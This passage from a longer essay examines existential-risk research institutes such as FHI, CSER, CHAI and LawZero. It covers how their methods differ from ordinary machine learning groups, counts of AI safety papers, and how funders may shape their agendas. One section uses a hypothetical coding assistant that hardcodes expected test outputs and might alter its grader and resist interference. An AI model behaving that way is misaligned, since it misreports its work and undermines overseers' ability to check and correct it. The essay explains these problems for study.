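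Cremer and Kemp (2024) published a new version of *Democratising Risk* in the field's own literature, as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, which also contains Beard and Torres's history. They had not softened their view, and now described the dominant approach as aligned with the interests of "elites who are also contributing to existential risk".

Cremer also proposed reforms to make decisions in effective altruism as a whole less centralised. Commenting on the movement's forum as CarlaZoeC, she complained that one of its leaders had admitted only after FTX collapsed that he had been wrong to give such measures low priority. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor. The podcast Critiques of EA (2023) links to a reply titled "The EA community does not own its donors' money", which is the main obstacle to such reforms. Researchers can change their own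 definitions and hiring, but they cannot vote on how donors spend their money.

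## How their work differs from that of an ordinary AI research group

Cremer and Kemp describe the study of existential risk as a field with its own assumptions. Yet much of its work on AI takes place at the same universities as ordinary computer science, and some of it appears at the same conferences. In an ordinary machine learning group, a professor, students and junior researchers design learning methods, test them and publish the results. FHI and CSER differ from such a group in almost everything they do, while CHAI differs much less.

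### Six points of comparison

The table's description of FHI is based on Sandberg's recollections. The column on CSER draws on the centre's publications, Feder's interviews and the mission statement of the Institute for Technology and Humanity. The information on CHAI comes from Open Philanthropy's account of the founding team and the centre's papers. The last column draws mainly on *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the safety research it discusses. The entries on computing describe methods but not budgets.

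| | FHI | CSER | CHAI | Ordinary machine learning group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it chooses questions | Importance for humanity's future, neglect by others, some hope of an answer | Extreme risks with overlapping causes and remedies | A suspected flaw in how the field designs machines | Topics with a clear target and a track record, which funders prefer |
| Disciplines | Philosophy, computer science, mathematics, economics | Humanities with social, natural and technical sciences | Mostly computer science, with some psychology | Computer science |
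| What counts as a result | A new concept, or an argument that changes priorities | Scenarios, policy advice, training exercises | A theorem or a method, tested in simulation or on people | A quick experiment, written up as a paper |
| Where it publishes | Journals, books, its own reports, later AI conferences | Its own reports, academic journals | AI conferences, some policy journals | Preprint servers and AI conferences |
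| Computing | Little: whiteboards, seminars, small mathematical models | Little: workshops and role-playing | From small simulated grids to training a neural network for Minecraft | Enough for modest models, far too little for the most advanced |
| Whom it tries to persuade | The public, officials, entrepreneurs, particular research fields | Officials, companies, military leaders | Other AI researchers | Other AI researchers |

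How a group chooses its questions affects most of the other rows. A machine learning group wants to do important work, as FHI did, but it has to work quickly because experiments take little time, competition is fierce, and a rival may publish the same idea first. A question that one experiment can settle in a few months is therefore much safer than one that may have no answer.

FHI still produced academic work. Sandberg counts 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and 5 books between November 2005 and July 2007.

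FHI's results were also harder to check, because a sceptical reader can argue with a new concept but can't test it by rerunning an experiment. Some results were hardly academic. In September 2019 Shahar Avin of CSER led a workshop at FHI that produced *Intelligence Rising*, a game for exploring how AI development might unfold. A doctoral student in machine learning would get little credit for a game, but it may teach an official more than a paper would.

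Eight members of FHI spoke to the British parliament and Bostrom addressed the United Nations, whereas machine learning researchers mostly address one another. Adam Gleave of FAR AI told Transformer that by the time of a conference, people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter.

### The same problem in four groups

Suppose a company trains an AI programming assistant by rewarding it whenever its code passes a set of tests. The assistant passes the tests on 90 of 100 tasks. On 30 of those 90, it has worked out what the tests check and written code that just returns the expected answers. That code would fail on any other input, so the company has 60 working programs instead of 90.

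Researchers call this reward hacking. It is one of five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016). In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller credit that paper with turning philosophers' worries about AI into a technical programme.

An ordinary group would try to close the gap between 90 and 60. It might hide some tests from the assistant, penalise code that contains the expected answers, and train the assistant again. If the number of working programs rose from 60 to 75, and the method also worked on other models, the group would have enough for a paper, which it would post online and submit to a conference. The company could use the method immediately. The paper would not need to discuss an assistant clever enough to guess the hidden tests.

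FHI would have started with that cleverer assistant. If the assistant could raise its score more by altering the program that marks the tests than by writing code, Bostrom's argument about instrumental convergence gives a reason to expect it to try, and to resist anyone who interfered. The researchers would have looked for exceptions to the argument and for ways to isolate such a system. They might have published in a philosophy journal such as *Minds and Machines*, where "The Superintelligent Will" appeared. This work would not have raised any assistant's test scores, but the argument would cover systems that did not exist yet.

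CHAI would ask why the assistant was so sure that passing the tests was the goal. Suppose that code written only to pass the tests is worth 1 if passing is all the user wants, and −1 if she wants a working program. Honest code takes longer to write and is worth 0.8 in both cases. An assistant that is certain the user cares only about the tests will cheat, because 1 is more than 0.8. An assistant that gives this reading a probability of *p* expects cheating to be worth

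*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1.

At *p* = 0.7 this is only 0.4, so the assistant writes honest code. It cheats only if *p* is above 0.9. CHAI's researchers would try to prove something similar for a wide class of problems, test it in simulation and submit it to an AI conference. They would compete with the ordinary group for space there, but they would have changed the machine's objective, not the tests. Carey's objection applies too, since the method fails if the assistant never considers that the user might want a working program.

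CSER would ask who depends on the code. If hospitals, banks and power companies all use the same assistant, their code may share hidden faults, and a criminal who knows how the assistant tends to write code could attack many of them at once. The centre might hold a workshop for security specialists and officials, write a few scenarios and publish a report recommending independent tests before anyone uses such code in essential services.

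Real institutes don't keep strictly to these roles. FHI worked with the reinsurance company Amlin on a problem much like the one given here to CSER: insurers rely on the same few imperfect models of catastrophes, so they could all be wrong at once. The project produced a scoring system for this risk in 2015, and FHI later handed the research on because it was not a natural fit.

The four groups would also learn of their mistakes at different speeds. Someone could show within weeks that the ordinary group's repair fails on a new model. Anyone can check CHAI's proof, but it is harder to check whether its assumptions hold for a real user. Nobody can fully test FHI's prediction until a sufficiently capable assistant exists, and by then the warning may be too late to help. This is the best reason to do FHI's kind of work early and to treat its conclusions with caution.

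### How much AI research concerns safety

For years, few ordinary groups would have studied reward hacking as a safety problem. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montréal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to what people feel towards a religious recruiter. She now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

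Conference papers show the same change. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on LessWrong, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine learning conferences, by their titles and abstracts. It counted 2,328 of them, or 4.2 per cent, as AI safety. The share was 0.3 per cent in 2019 (9 papers) and 1.5 per cent in 2023 (101 papers), then rose to 4.2 per cent in 2024 and 8.3 per cent in 2026 (999 papers, excluding that year's NeurIPS).

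Other counts give quite different shares. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, puts safety at about 2 per cent of all AI research from 2018 to 2023, or about 45,000 articles. It uses a very broad definition of safety but compares it with AI research of every kind. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers only generative AI research from five companies and six universities, and counts 1,178 papers on safety and reliability out of 9,439, or 12.5 per cent. The figures are compatible because each count uses a different definition of safety and a different total. The rise within the LessWrong series is better evidence than the share in any single count.

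Most of the new papers come from people with no visible connection to the institutes. The LessWrong analysis also searched the full text of the safety papers for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and confirmed a link in about 600 of some 2,300. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had one, compared with 150 of 954, or 16 per cent, in 2026. This decline looks large, although the post calls it slight and nine papers are too few to give a reliable starting point. The search probably missed about a tenth of the links, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17.5 per cent.

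MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, led the most papers (48), followed by Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). If papers with at least one co-author from an organisation are counted, the companies come first, with 107 for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. Among universities, ETO's *AI safety* ranks Carnegie Mellon first for 2019 to 2024, with 646 articles by its broad definition, and China's Tsinghua second, with 588. Berkeley has 412, but that includes everyone at the university, not only CHAI. Neither Oxford nor Cambridge is in the top ten, which is not surprising because their institutes put so much of their effort into books, reports and advice.

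The safety papers at the conferences also concentrate on only some of the institutes' subjects. The largest topic in the LessWrong count is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, with 657 papers, followed by methods of alignment training with 457. Agent foundations, which MIRI pursued for years, has 27 papers, policy and governance 26, and strategy and forecasting 8. The last three together make up less than 3 per cent of the safety papers. Researchers on these topics often publish elsewhere, so the count doesn't prove that the topics are neglected, but it does show that machine learning researchers have taken up CHAI's kind of question much more readily than FHI's.

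The 8.3 per cent figure may also overstate interest in existential risk, because the classification did not measure whether a paper was relevant to extinction, and the boundary between safety and neighbouring topics such as truthfulness is vague.

### How far safety and ethics researchers work together

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that people who study present harms and people who study future dangers should know each other's work. Roytburg and Miller tested how often the two groups write papers together. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 left, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms, and 609 matched both. They then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with just one paper.

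They found that 83.1 per cent of the links stayed within one camp. The figure was 73.5 per cent for links involving a safety researcher and 68.2 per cent for those involving an ethics researcher. The overall rate is higher than both of the others because a link between the camps counts once in the overall rate but lowers both of the separate ones. For example, 100 links between two safety researchers, 77 between two ethics researchers and 36 between the camps would give almost exactly the reported rates.

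That calculation allows for only two kinds of author, yet Roytburg and Miller class 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers as mixed, because their papers contain terms from both fields. They seem to have either left these people out of the calculation or assigned each of them to one field. Either way, the 83.1 per cent figure doesn't show how many researchers already work in both.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. A few prolific people connect the rest in almost any group of scientists, so this finding is weak evidence about safety and ethics in particular. Path length is a better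 measure of separation. Only 16.9 per cent of safety-ethics pairs can reach each other through five or fewer links, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels, which is a real but moderate gap.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) cites Roytburg and Miller's study as showing that each community mostly cites itself, but the study measured only co-authorship. The evidence on citations between the fields comes from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). They collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025, about half of them from the two main AI ethics conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference entirely of its own, so they took the other half from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

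A language model then classified each paper by how it treated the other field. It classified 60 per cent of the safety papers and 75 per cent of the ethics papers as never referring to the other field. Only 163 papers engaged with the other field or combined the two sets of concerns to any real extent. Of these, 59 tried to connect the two fields' problems and 32 rejected the other side's whole approach. Such rejection was rare on both sides, but about four times as common in ethics papers as in safety papers.

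Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model by scoring 272 papers themselves. Their agreement with it was modest at first, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found them persuasive, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. Seeing the reasons probably pulled their judgement towards the model's, so the finer distinctions are uncertain. The result on whether a paper mentions the other field depends less on judgement.

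It is less clear that so little exchange between AI safety and AI ethics is a problem. Specialists often ignore neighbouring fields, and neither study measures another pair, such as computer vision and robotics, in the same way. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether safety and ethics are unusually separate.

The two fields do overlap on questions of values. Of the 59 papers that seriously engage with the other field, about a third discuss moral reasoning, compared with a tenth of the rest. In the case of the programming assistant, an ethics researcher might ask whose wishes the tests represent, a question close to CHAI's. Engineering methods hardly pass between the fields. None of the 59 papers deals with making models robust against attack, a topic that a fifth of the papers that don't engage with the other field address.

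### What has changed since 2016

Open Philanthropy hoped CHAI would help safety work gain a place within machine learning. Safety work now has that place, but much of its growth came after 2023 and from people outside the institutes, so CHAI deserves only part of the credit.

CHAI has always been fairly similar to an ordinary research group. When it was founded, Russell already had about $280,000 from DARPA, the American military research agency. An engineer with no interest in extinction risk could use AssistanceZero to build a more helpful assistant. CHAI and ordinary groups that publish on alignment now use similar methods and compete for the same readers. CHAI still differs in its willingness to question whether a machine should have a fixed objective at all.

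FHI moved in the same direction. In 2016, for example, Armstrong and Laurent Orseau presented work on AI systems that people can safely interrupt at a computer science conference. Meanwhile, ordinary researchers began to post papers online before peer review and rely on social media to find readers, as safety researchers also do.

Access to computing power distinguishes the institutes from ordinary research groups less than it used to, because both now have far less than the AI companies. Less than a decade ago, a university could train a leading language model with a handful of graphics processors, the chips that do most of the calculation in AI. According to Transformer, a frontier model in 2025 needed more than 100,000. Academics can still study the models companies offer to the public, but *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* argues that they probably need legal protection to do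 so properly. These limits hamper CHAI, which tests its ideas on working systems, more than they hamper researchers who do philosophy.

The safety community outside the universities still has its own ways of producing knowledge. A talk announced by CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, listed four: careers advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. FHI helped create this culture by starting *Overcoming Bias*, the 2006 group blog that led to LessWrong. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they avoided the usual conferences, they said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or that they were too busy.

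Some of them have a better reason for avoiding peer review, which is that it takes too long. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years in other fields. But avoiding peer review has drawbacks. Language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering methods that language research already had. Other critics compare studies of "scheming" AI with the ape language research of 50 years ago, in which hopeful scientists read too much into what the animals did. These criticisms apply more to the newer non-profits and the companies than to CHAI, which submits its work for peer review.

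The largest remaining difference is in the choice of questions. A student can now write a thesis on reward hacking in almost any good computer science department, but few departments will yet pay someone to work out whether reward hacking is the most important problem.

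## Who pays for them, and whether the funders set the agenda

If few departments will pay someone to work out which problem matters most, the money has to come from elsewhere. Until 2025, most of it came from a few private donors, several of whom shared the institutes' view of the future. Cremer and Kemp criticized this dependence, although the institutes could reply that hardly anyone else had offered to fund them.

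### The main grants

Sandberg gives a fairly full account of FHI's income, and Open Philanthropy has published pages on its grants to CHAI. The figures for LawZero come from its own announcement (LawZero, 2026) and from a Canadian business news report, The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*.

| Institute | Funder | Sum | Years | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
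| FHI | James Martin's school at Oxford | £1.3m | 2006–2012 | Starting and running the institute |
| FHI | The same school's technology programme | £1.2m | 2012–2014 | Long-range technological change and its effects on society |
| FHI | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9m | 2013–2016 | Systemic risk in insurance |
| FHI | Private donors | About £0.76m | Before 2016 | Mostly general support |
| FHI | Future of Life Institute | $1.8m | 2015 | AI safety research |
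| FHI | European Research Council | €2m | Mid-2010s | Decisions under extreme uncertainty |
| FHI | Open Philanthropy | £1.6m | 2017 | General support |
| FHI | Open Philanthropy | £13.3m | 2018 | Expansion |
| CSER | Jaan Tallinn | Not stated | From 2012 | Lectures, workshops and grant applications |
| CFI | Leverhulme Trust | £10m | Ten years, announced in 2015 | Starting the centre and its partner groups |
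| CHAI | Open Philanthropy | $5.6m | Five years from 2016 | Starting the centre |
| CHAI | Open Philanthropy | $0.2m | Two years from 2019 | Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers |
| CHAI | Open Philanthropy | $12.0m | Five years from 2021 | More research and student training |
| LawZero | Private donors | US$30m (reported) | 2025 | Starting the institute |
| LawZero | Canada and Germany | Up to C$300m | Announced in 2026 | Staff, computing and a Berlin office |

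The Martin school, Amlin and private donors gave FHI roughly £4.2 million up to 2016. Open Philanthropy's two grants came to £14.9 million, about three and a half times as much. The £4.2 million leaves out the European Union's money for research on human enhancement, as well as awards from the Future of Life Institute and the European Research Council, which together were worth perhaps £2.7 million at the exchange rates of the time. Even with those two awards included, Open Philanthropy promised about twice as much in two years as these other funders had given since 2005.

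FHI did not spend all of this money, because the philosophy faculty could not process enough appointments and then froze hiring. Open Philanthropy therefore paid for a smaller share of FHI's research than its share of the money promised to FHI.

### Who the funders are and what they want

Even FHI's most sympathetic early backer wanted something in return. James Martin believed that humanity faced a "make or break century", and FHI's job within his Oxford school was to look for long-term issues that cut across the other institutes' more specific subjects. The school also wanted its researchers to be able to answer "so what?" by explaining how their findings could change the world. When they could, the school helped pay for advising policy-makers abroad.

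Research councils and traditional trusts mostly want original work that other academics respect. The European Research Council's €2 million paid for a project on how to improve on the precautionary principle, the rule that people should avoid actions that might do serious harm until someone shows they are safe. That subject interested FHI but did not commit anyone to a view about AI. The Leverhulme Trust's money for the Cambridge centre was similarly broad, and the $1.5 million over ten years that Russell received from the trust was probably Berkeley's share of it.

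Jaan Tallinn has been more closely involved. He helped found two of the institutes he supported, so he influenced their purpose before they had any researchers. He has also invested in AI companies, including DeepMind and Anthropic, and is the main contributor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risk. Someone who thinks AI may end humanity can have good reasons to invest in a company that promises to be careful, but he is then funding both sides of any argument about slowing AI development.

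Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provided most of the money for the grants that Open Philanthropy recommended. Like FHI, Open Philanthropy looked for important, neglected subjects where more effort might help. It wanted to build a field as well as obtain research results. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* says that some of its grants, including those to GovAI, are meant to "identify and empower highly capable individuals" with a passion for making transformative AI benefit the world. Research councils usually judge the quality of a project, but Open Philanthropy also considered the applicant's motivation.

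Sam Bankman-Fried became another large donor to effective altruist causes shortly before FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he founded, collapsed in November 2022. Institutes that had hoped for a second big funder then depended mainly on Open Philanthropy again. The collapse also showed how much funding could depend on the price of one risky asset.

### The grant that launched CHAI

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years for CHAI, or about $1.1 million a year. Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. The grant would therefore cover much of the first year's spending, but only about 16 per cent of the annual budget he eventually hoped for.

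Besides the Leverhulme money, Russell had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute and the $280,000 from DARPA. He had already committed most of these funds, or soon would, and did not plan to announce such a centre without substantial new support. He had also applied for $7 million to $10 million over ten years from the National Science Foundation, a major funder of scientific research at American universities.

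Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result of that application, which was many months away, and competition for such grants was intense. Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to give CHAI much soon, and it thought Russell could recruit more easily with several years of funding secured.

Open Philanthropy mainly hoped to attract more people to AI safety. Curious researchers would have somewhere to learn about the subject and might then change careers, while those already committed could spend more time on it. Open Philanthropy had been studying how earlier donors helped to create academic fields, and had the impression that the successful ones very often paid for new university centres. It also knew of no other academic as senior and mainstream as Russell who was so focused on the risks it cared about, and it considered him a good communicator whose colleagues respected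 him.

None of these reasons required CHAI to reach a particular conclusion. The formal model of the assistance game also predated the grant, so Open Philanthropy did not invent the centre's best-known idea. But it strongly influenced whether and when the centre opened. It had discussed supporting Russell several times, and the talks turned to a concrete plan for a centre only after it made AI risk a major priority for 2016.

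### How the funder's forecast turned out

Open Philanthropy also recorded a prediction that there was a 50 per cent chance that, in two years, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the funder's technical advisers would think CHAI had a reasonably good reputation in the field.

Both parts had to come true. If they were equally likely and independent, a joint chance of about 50 per cent means each had a chance of about 71 per cent. The budget target was demanding because the launch grant supplied only $1.1 million a year. The Leverhulme Trust was providing about $0.15 million, and the application to the National Science Foundation, if successful, would have added between $0.7 million and $1 million a year. Together these would have brought CHAI to about the $2 million it needed.

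CHAI spent about $1.45 million in 2018 and $2 million in 2019. It seems to have reached the spending target about a year late, so the forecast failed even if Open Philanthropy's advisers admired its work. The best evidence of the advisers' opinion is that Open Philanthropy later renewed its support with a much larger grant, which it would hardly have done if they thought badly of the centre.

A single forecast of this kind is almost no evidence of the forecaster's skill. One common scoring method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way. Judging the forecaster would require many such forecasts, about half of which should come true. Open Philanthropy acknowledges in its review of its own forecasting that people usually score their own predictions, and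 that the scored forecasts may not be representative of the rest.

A funder can also help make its own forecast come true. If CHAI had been short of the target in the summer of 2018, another grant from Open Philanthropy could have closed the gap without showing that anyone else valued the centre. The amount CHAI raised from other donors would have been a better test of whether it had established itself. Recording the forecast was still useful, because it made it harder to claim afterwards that CHAI had grown exactly as expected.

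### What has paid for CHAI since

In November 2019 Open Philanthropy gave CHAI another $200,000 over two years for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. It also supported CHAI indirectly through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate non-profit that helps university researchers. A grant of $705,000 the same month paid in part for machine learning researchers whom the non-profit had hired to work with CHAI, according to the funder's description, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)*. A later grant of $1,050,000 paid for interns' stipends, software and computing, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*.

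The largest grant came in January 2021. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists it as $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.4 million a year. That annual amount was more than twice that of the launch grant and more than CHAI had spent from all sources in 2019, but only about a third of the budget Russell had once hoped for.

The centre had therefore not found many other large supporters. *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of effective altruism, says that by June 2022 CHAI had received a little more than $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy, about $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy gave 95 per cent of this money, but the entry covers only these three sources, so its true share was somewhat lower. The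 direct grants in the table add up to about $0.6 million more than the entry's figure, probably because Open Philanthropy increased the 2021 grant amount in an April 2024 update.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) lists four sponsors on its website: Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, the Leverhulme Trust and CITRIS, a technology research institute of the University of California. The five-year grant from 2021 would have run out around the beginning of 2026, and the Leverhulme Trust's ten-year funding ends at about the same time. It is not clear how much any of the four now gives. If nobody has replaced the 2021 grant, CHAI has lost income larger than its budget of a few years ago.

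### The case that funders shape the research

The simplest argument that funders set the agenda is that an institute can hardly afford to lose a source that provides nearly all its money. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety exit grant October 2023* shows what such a loss looks like. The Center for AI Safety, directed by the former CHAI researcher Dan Hendrycks, received $1,866,559 as a final "exit grant", enough for about one year. A funder may stop for many reasons, and a year's notice is considerate, but directors of similar institutes know how little time they would have to find a replacement, and this can influence them even if the funder never makes a threat.

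Funders and researchers have also often known one another and shared views before a grant was made. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the 2021 grant to CHAI for Open Philanthropy, had written reports on technological risks with Bostrom and Ord in 2014. Sandberg calls Open Philanthropy a foundation "aligned with FHI's mission". People who share assumptions may work together well, but they are poorly placed to notice when an assumption is wrong. Open Philanthropy's own advisers were also going to judge CHAI's reputation, and a computer scientist who thought the whole subject misguided might have judged it differently.

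Funders can change the balance of opinion in a field by choosing which groups to support, even if no one changes their mind for money. Suppose five of ten research groups think extinction from AI is likely, five think it unlikely, and a donor can support only half of them. If the donor chooses four of the worried groups and one of the doubtful ones, and the others close, the share of groups that think extinction likely rises from half to four fifths. An official who surveys the field will then find a much stronger consensus than existed at the start, even though every group has reported its honest opinion throughout.

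### The case that they do not

FHI's experience, by contrast, suggests that academic funders, more clearly than Open Philanthropy, made researchers work on subjects they would not have chosen. In a comment from its early years that Sandberg quotes, FHI blamed its scattered research on a shortage of private donations. It had to "chase academic funding pots", and these grants obliged it to do work less relevant to the problems it cared about. The EU wanted a study of human enhancement and Amlin wanted to know about insurance, whereas Open Philanthropy's money left FHI free to choose its subjects.

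The comment was partly an appeal for money, however. It added that it would be unfortunate if private funders held the less relevant work against the institute. A researcher who already wants to do what a donor wants will also hardly notice any constraints that come with the money. The comment is good evidence that philanthropists did not change FHI's agenda, but it can't show whether they would have supported a different one.

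Bostrom was writing about superintelligence, and FHI had hired its first AI safety researchers, years before Open Philanthropy made its first major grant to the institute. Later donors cannot have caused this early work, although their money can explain why these ideas grew and others did not.

FHI's research also became more varied after its income rose. Its researchers could start their own subgroups, including teams on biological safety and the ethics of future populations and a project on how to set global priorities. But all three subjects also interest effective altruists, so the variety had limits. Disagreements within and between the institutes are better evidence of independence from donors. While working at FHI, Drexler questioned Bostrom's picture of AI and Cremer criticised the whole field. Donors with similar beliefs have supported both MIRI, which wants frontier AI development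 to stop, and GovAI, whose researchers have mostly looked for ways to regulate it.

The evidence so far suggests that funders influenced the field mainly by choosing which people and institutes could continue. There is little sign that they dictated findings. This makes a fairly strong case that the institutes are honest, but a weaker one that their conclusions are right, because honest people whom a donor selected for their beliefs can still share the same mistakes.

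### What evidence would decide the question

The best test would compare how institutes' research changed after a large grant with how it changed at similar institutes that never received one. Suppose that papers about extinction rise from 20 to 50 per cent of one centre's output after a donor arrives, and from 20 to 40 per cent at similar centres without the donor. Most of the increase then reflects something that affected all the centres, such as progress in AI, and the donor could account for about 10 of the 30 percentage points. Someone who looked only at the centre with the grant might attribute all 30 to the donor.

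The fall of FTX offers an unusually good test of whether funders set the agenda, because its donations stopped when a cryptocurrency exchange failed, not because anyone had reconsidered the research. If groups that lost the money soon changed their subjects or became less alarmed about AI, that would suggest that the donor had influenced them. If they shrank but otherwise carried on as before, that would suggest that the donor had mainly selected people who already held those views.

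Rejected applications would show more about selection. A funder could give outside researchers a confidential list of all applicants and their earlier publications, so that they could check whether sceptics did worse than believers with equally good records. This would still miss sceptics who never applied because they expected to be rejected. Grant agreements matter too, especially any terms that let a funder see a paper before publication or delay its release. Researchers could also record their estimates of the risk from AI before taking a grant and again some years later. If those who had moved to jobs unconnected to these donors gave much lower estimates, the critics would have a stronger case.

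### Governments begin to pay

In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised LawZero more than all the other grants in the table combined. LawZero describes the sum as "up to" C$300 million, so it may receive less. TVN24's Polish news report *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* says Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, which the report values at over C$160 million. Before then, LawZero had received its first private donations, followed by a grant from the Gates Foundation.

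Governments can pay for more computing than all but a few donors to the institutes could, and they answer to voters, which partly answers Cremer and Kemp's complaint about billionaires. But governments also have aims other than safety. Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) says that the two countries hope to strengthen their own AI capacity and depend less on foreign technology, and mentions LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation. When the funding followed, Canada's AI minister spoke of "sovereign AI capacity", its industry minister of good jobs, and Germany's digital minister of technological sovereignty.

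These aims fit LawZero's plans as long as Scientist AI works. But if its researchers found that a larger version was dangerous, or that the money would do more good elsewhere, they would have to disappoint ministers who had promised voters an industry, perhaps after spending heavily on computers in Canada. LawZero's non-profit status is meant to protect it from such pressures, according to BetaKit, but a government could still end its payments. So far Bengio has not softened his views in public, and his call for a halt is unlikely to please a minister for AI innovation.

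Britain has instead spread its money among many researchers. The UK AI Security Institute set up the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million, and has since raised the total to £27 million and announced the first 60 grants. When it joined, the Government of Canada (2025) explained that the project also offers researchers computing power and, for commercial ideas, venture capital. With 60 recipients, the project depends less on one person's theory than LawZero does. But its advisers, who include Bengio, have strong views, and officials still decide what counts as alignment research.

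### Money from the companies under study

The Alignment Project typically gives grants of £50,000 to £1 million, on topics ranging from cryptography to economics. OpenAI gave it $7.5 million, roughly a fifth of the total, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, and said that the money would not influence how the project selects research. That assurance is more credible because the British institute, not OpenAI, runs the selection. Still, a project that came to rely on such gifts might hesitate to fund research that would embarrass a donor.

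The AI Safety Fund is less separate from its corporate funders than it once was. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI paid for it together with several foundations and Tallinn, and the independent Meridian Institute managed it. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, took over, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address urgent obstacles. This is a sensible use of a small fund, but it leaves little room for research on whether the companies should be building these systems at all.

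The OpenAI Foundation could become far richer than any of the older funders. It controls OpenAI, and in March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion in grants within a year, compared with about $7.6 million in 2024. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the money will also fund health research and work on AI's effects on jobs and children's mental health, so only part will go to safety. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba will lead the work on "A.I. resilience", which includes making models safer and preparing for biological threats. The foundation's 2024 grants included $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on controlling superintelligent AI, though Observer does not say whether any of it went to CHAI.

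The foundation's wealth is largely a 26 per cent stake in OpenAI, which Observer values at around $130 billion. If research or regulation reduced the company's value by a tenth, the foundation would lose about $13 billion, thirteen times what it promised to give away in a year. Its directors may be sincere about safety, but they would be funding research that could make the foundation poorer. The foundation also controls OpenAI, so it could probably reduce the danger more by directing the company than through any grant. An institute that took the foundation's money would find it hard to say so.

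Even philanthropists who have no part in running AI companies may come to depend on their success. Redwood Research, one of the organisations that investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, the next wave of philanthropic money could be $40 billion a year but depends on two stock market listings. Even 1 per cent of that would be $400 million a year, more than all the sums in the table combined. The $40 billion is only a projection, since nobody knows what the shares will be worth or how much the new shareholders will give away.

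One reasonable argument for paying for safety research with shares in AI companies is that the shares gain value as the companies advance and the danger grows, so the institutes get more money when they most need it. If progress stalls, they get less money but also have less to do. The argument does not apply to an institute that wants to stop the companies. If MIRI persuaded governments to halt frontier development, the shares would probably collapse, and the donors who owned them would have funded the campaign that caused their losses. Some people would accept that loss to prevent extinction, but an institute that plans to ask for a halt would be wise to find out beforehand whether its donors would.

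## Whether a university is a good home for this work

An institute that takes money from AI companies, or from people who own shares in them, may hesitate to criticise those companies. A university partly protects researchers from this pressure, because it pays professors whether or not a company likes what they write. But universities put pressure on researchers too. FHI spent its last years in dispute with the faculty that housed it, and a large part of its biggest grant was unspent when Oxford closed the institute.

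### What a university gives and what it asks for

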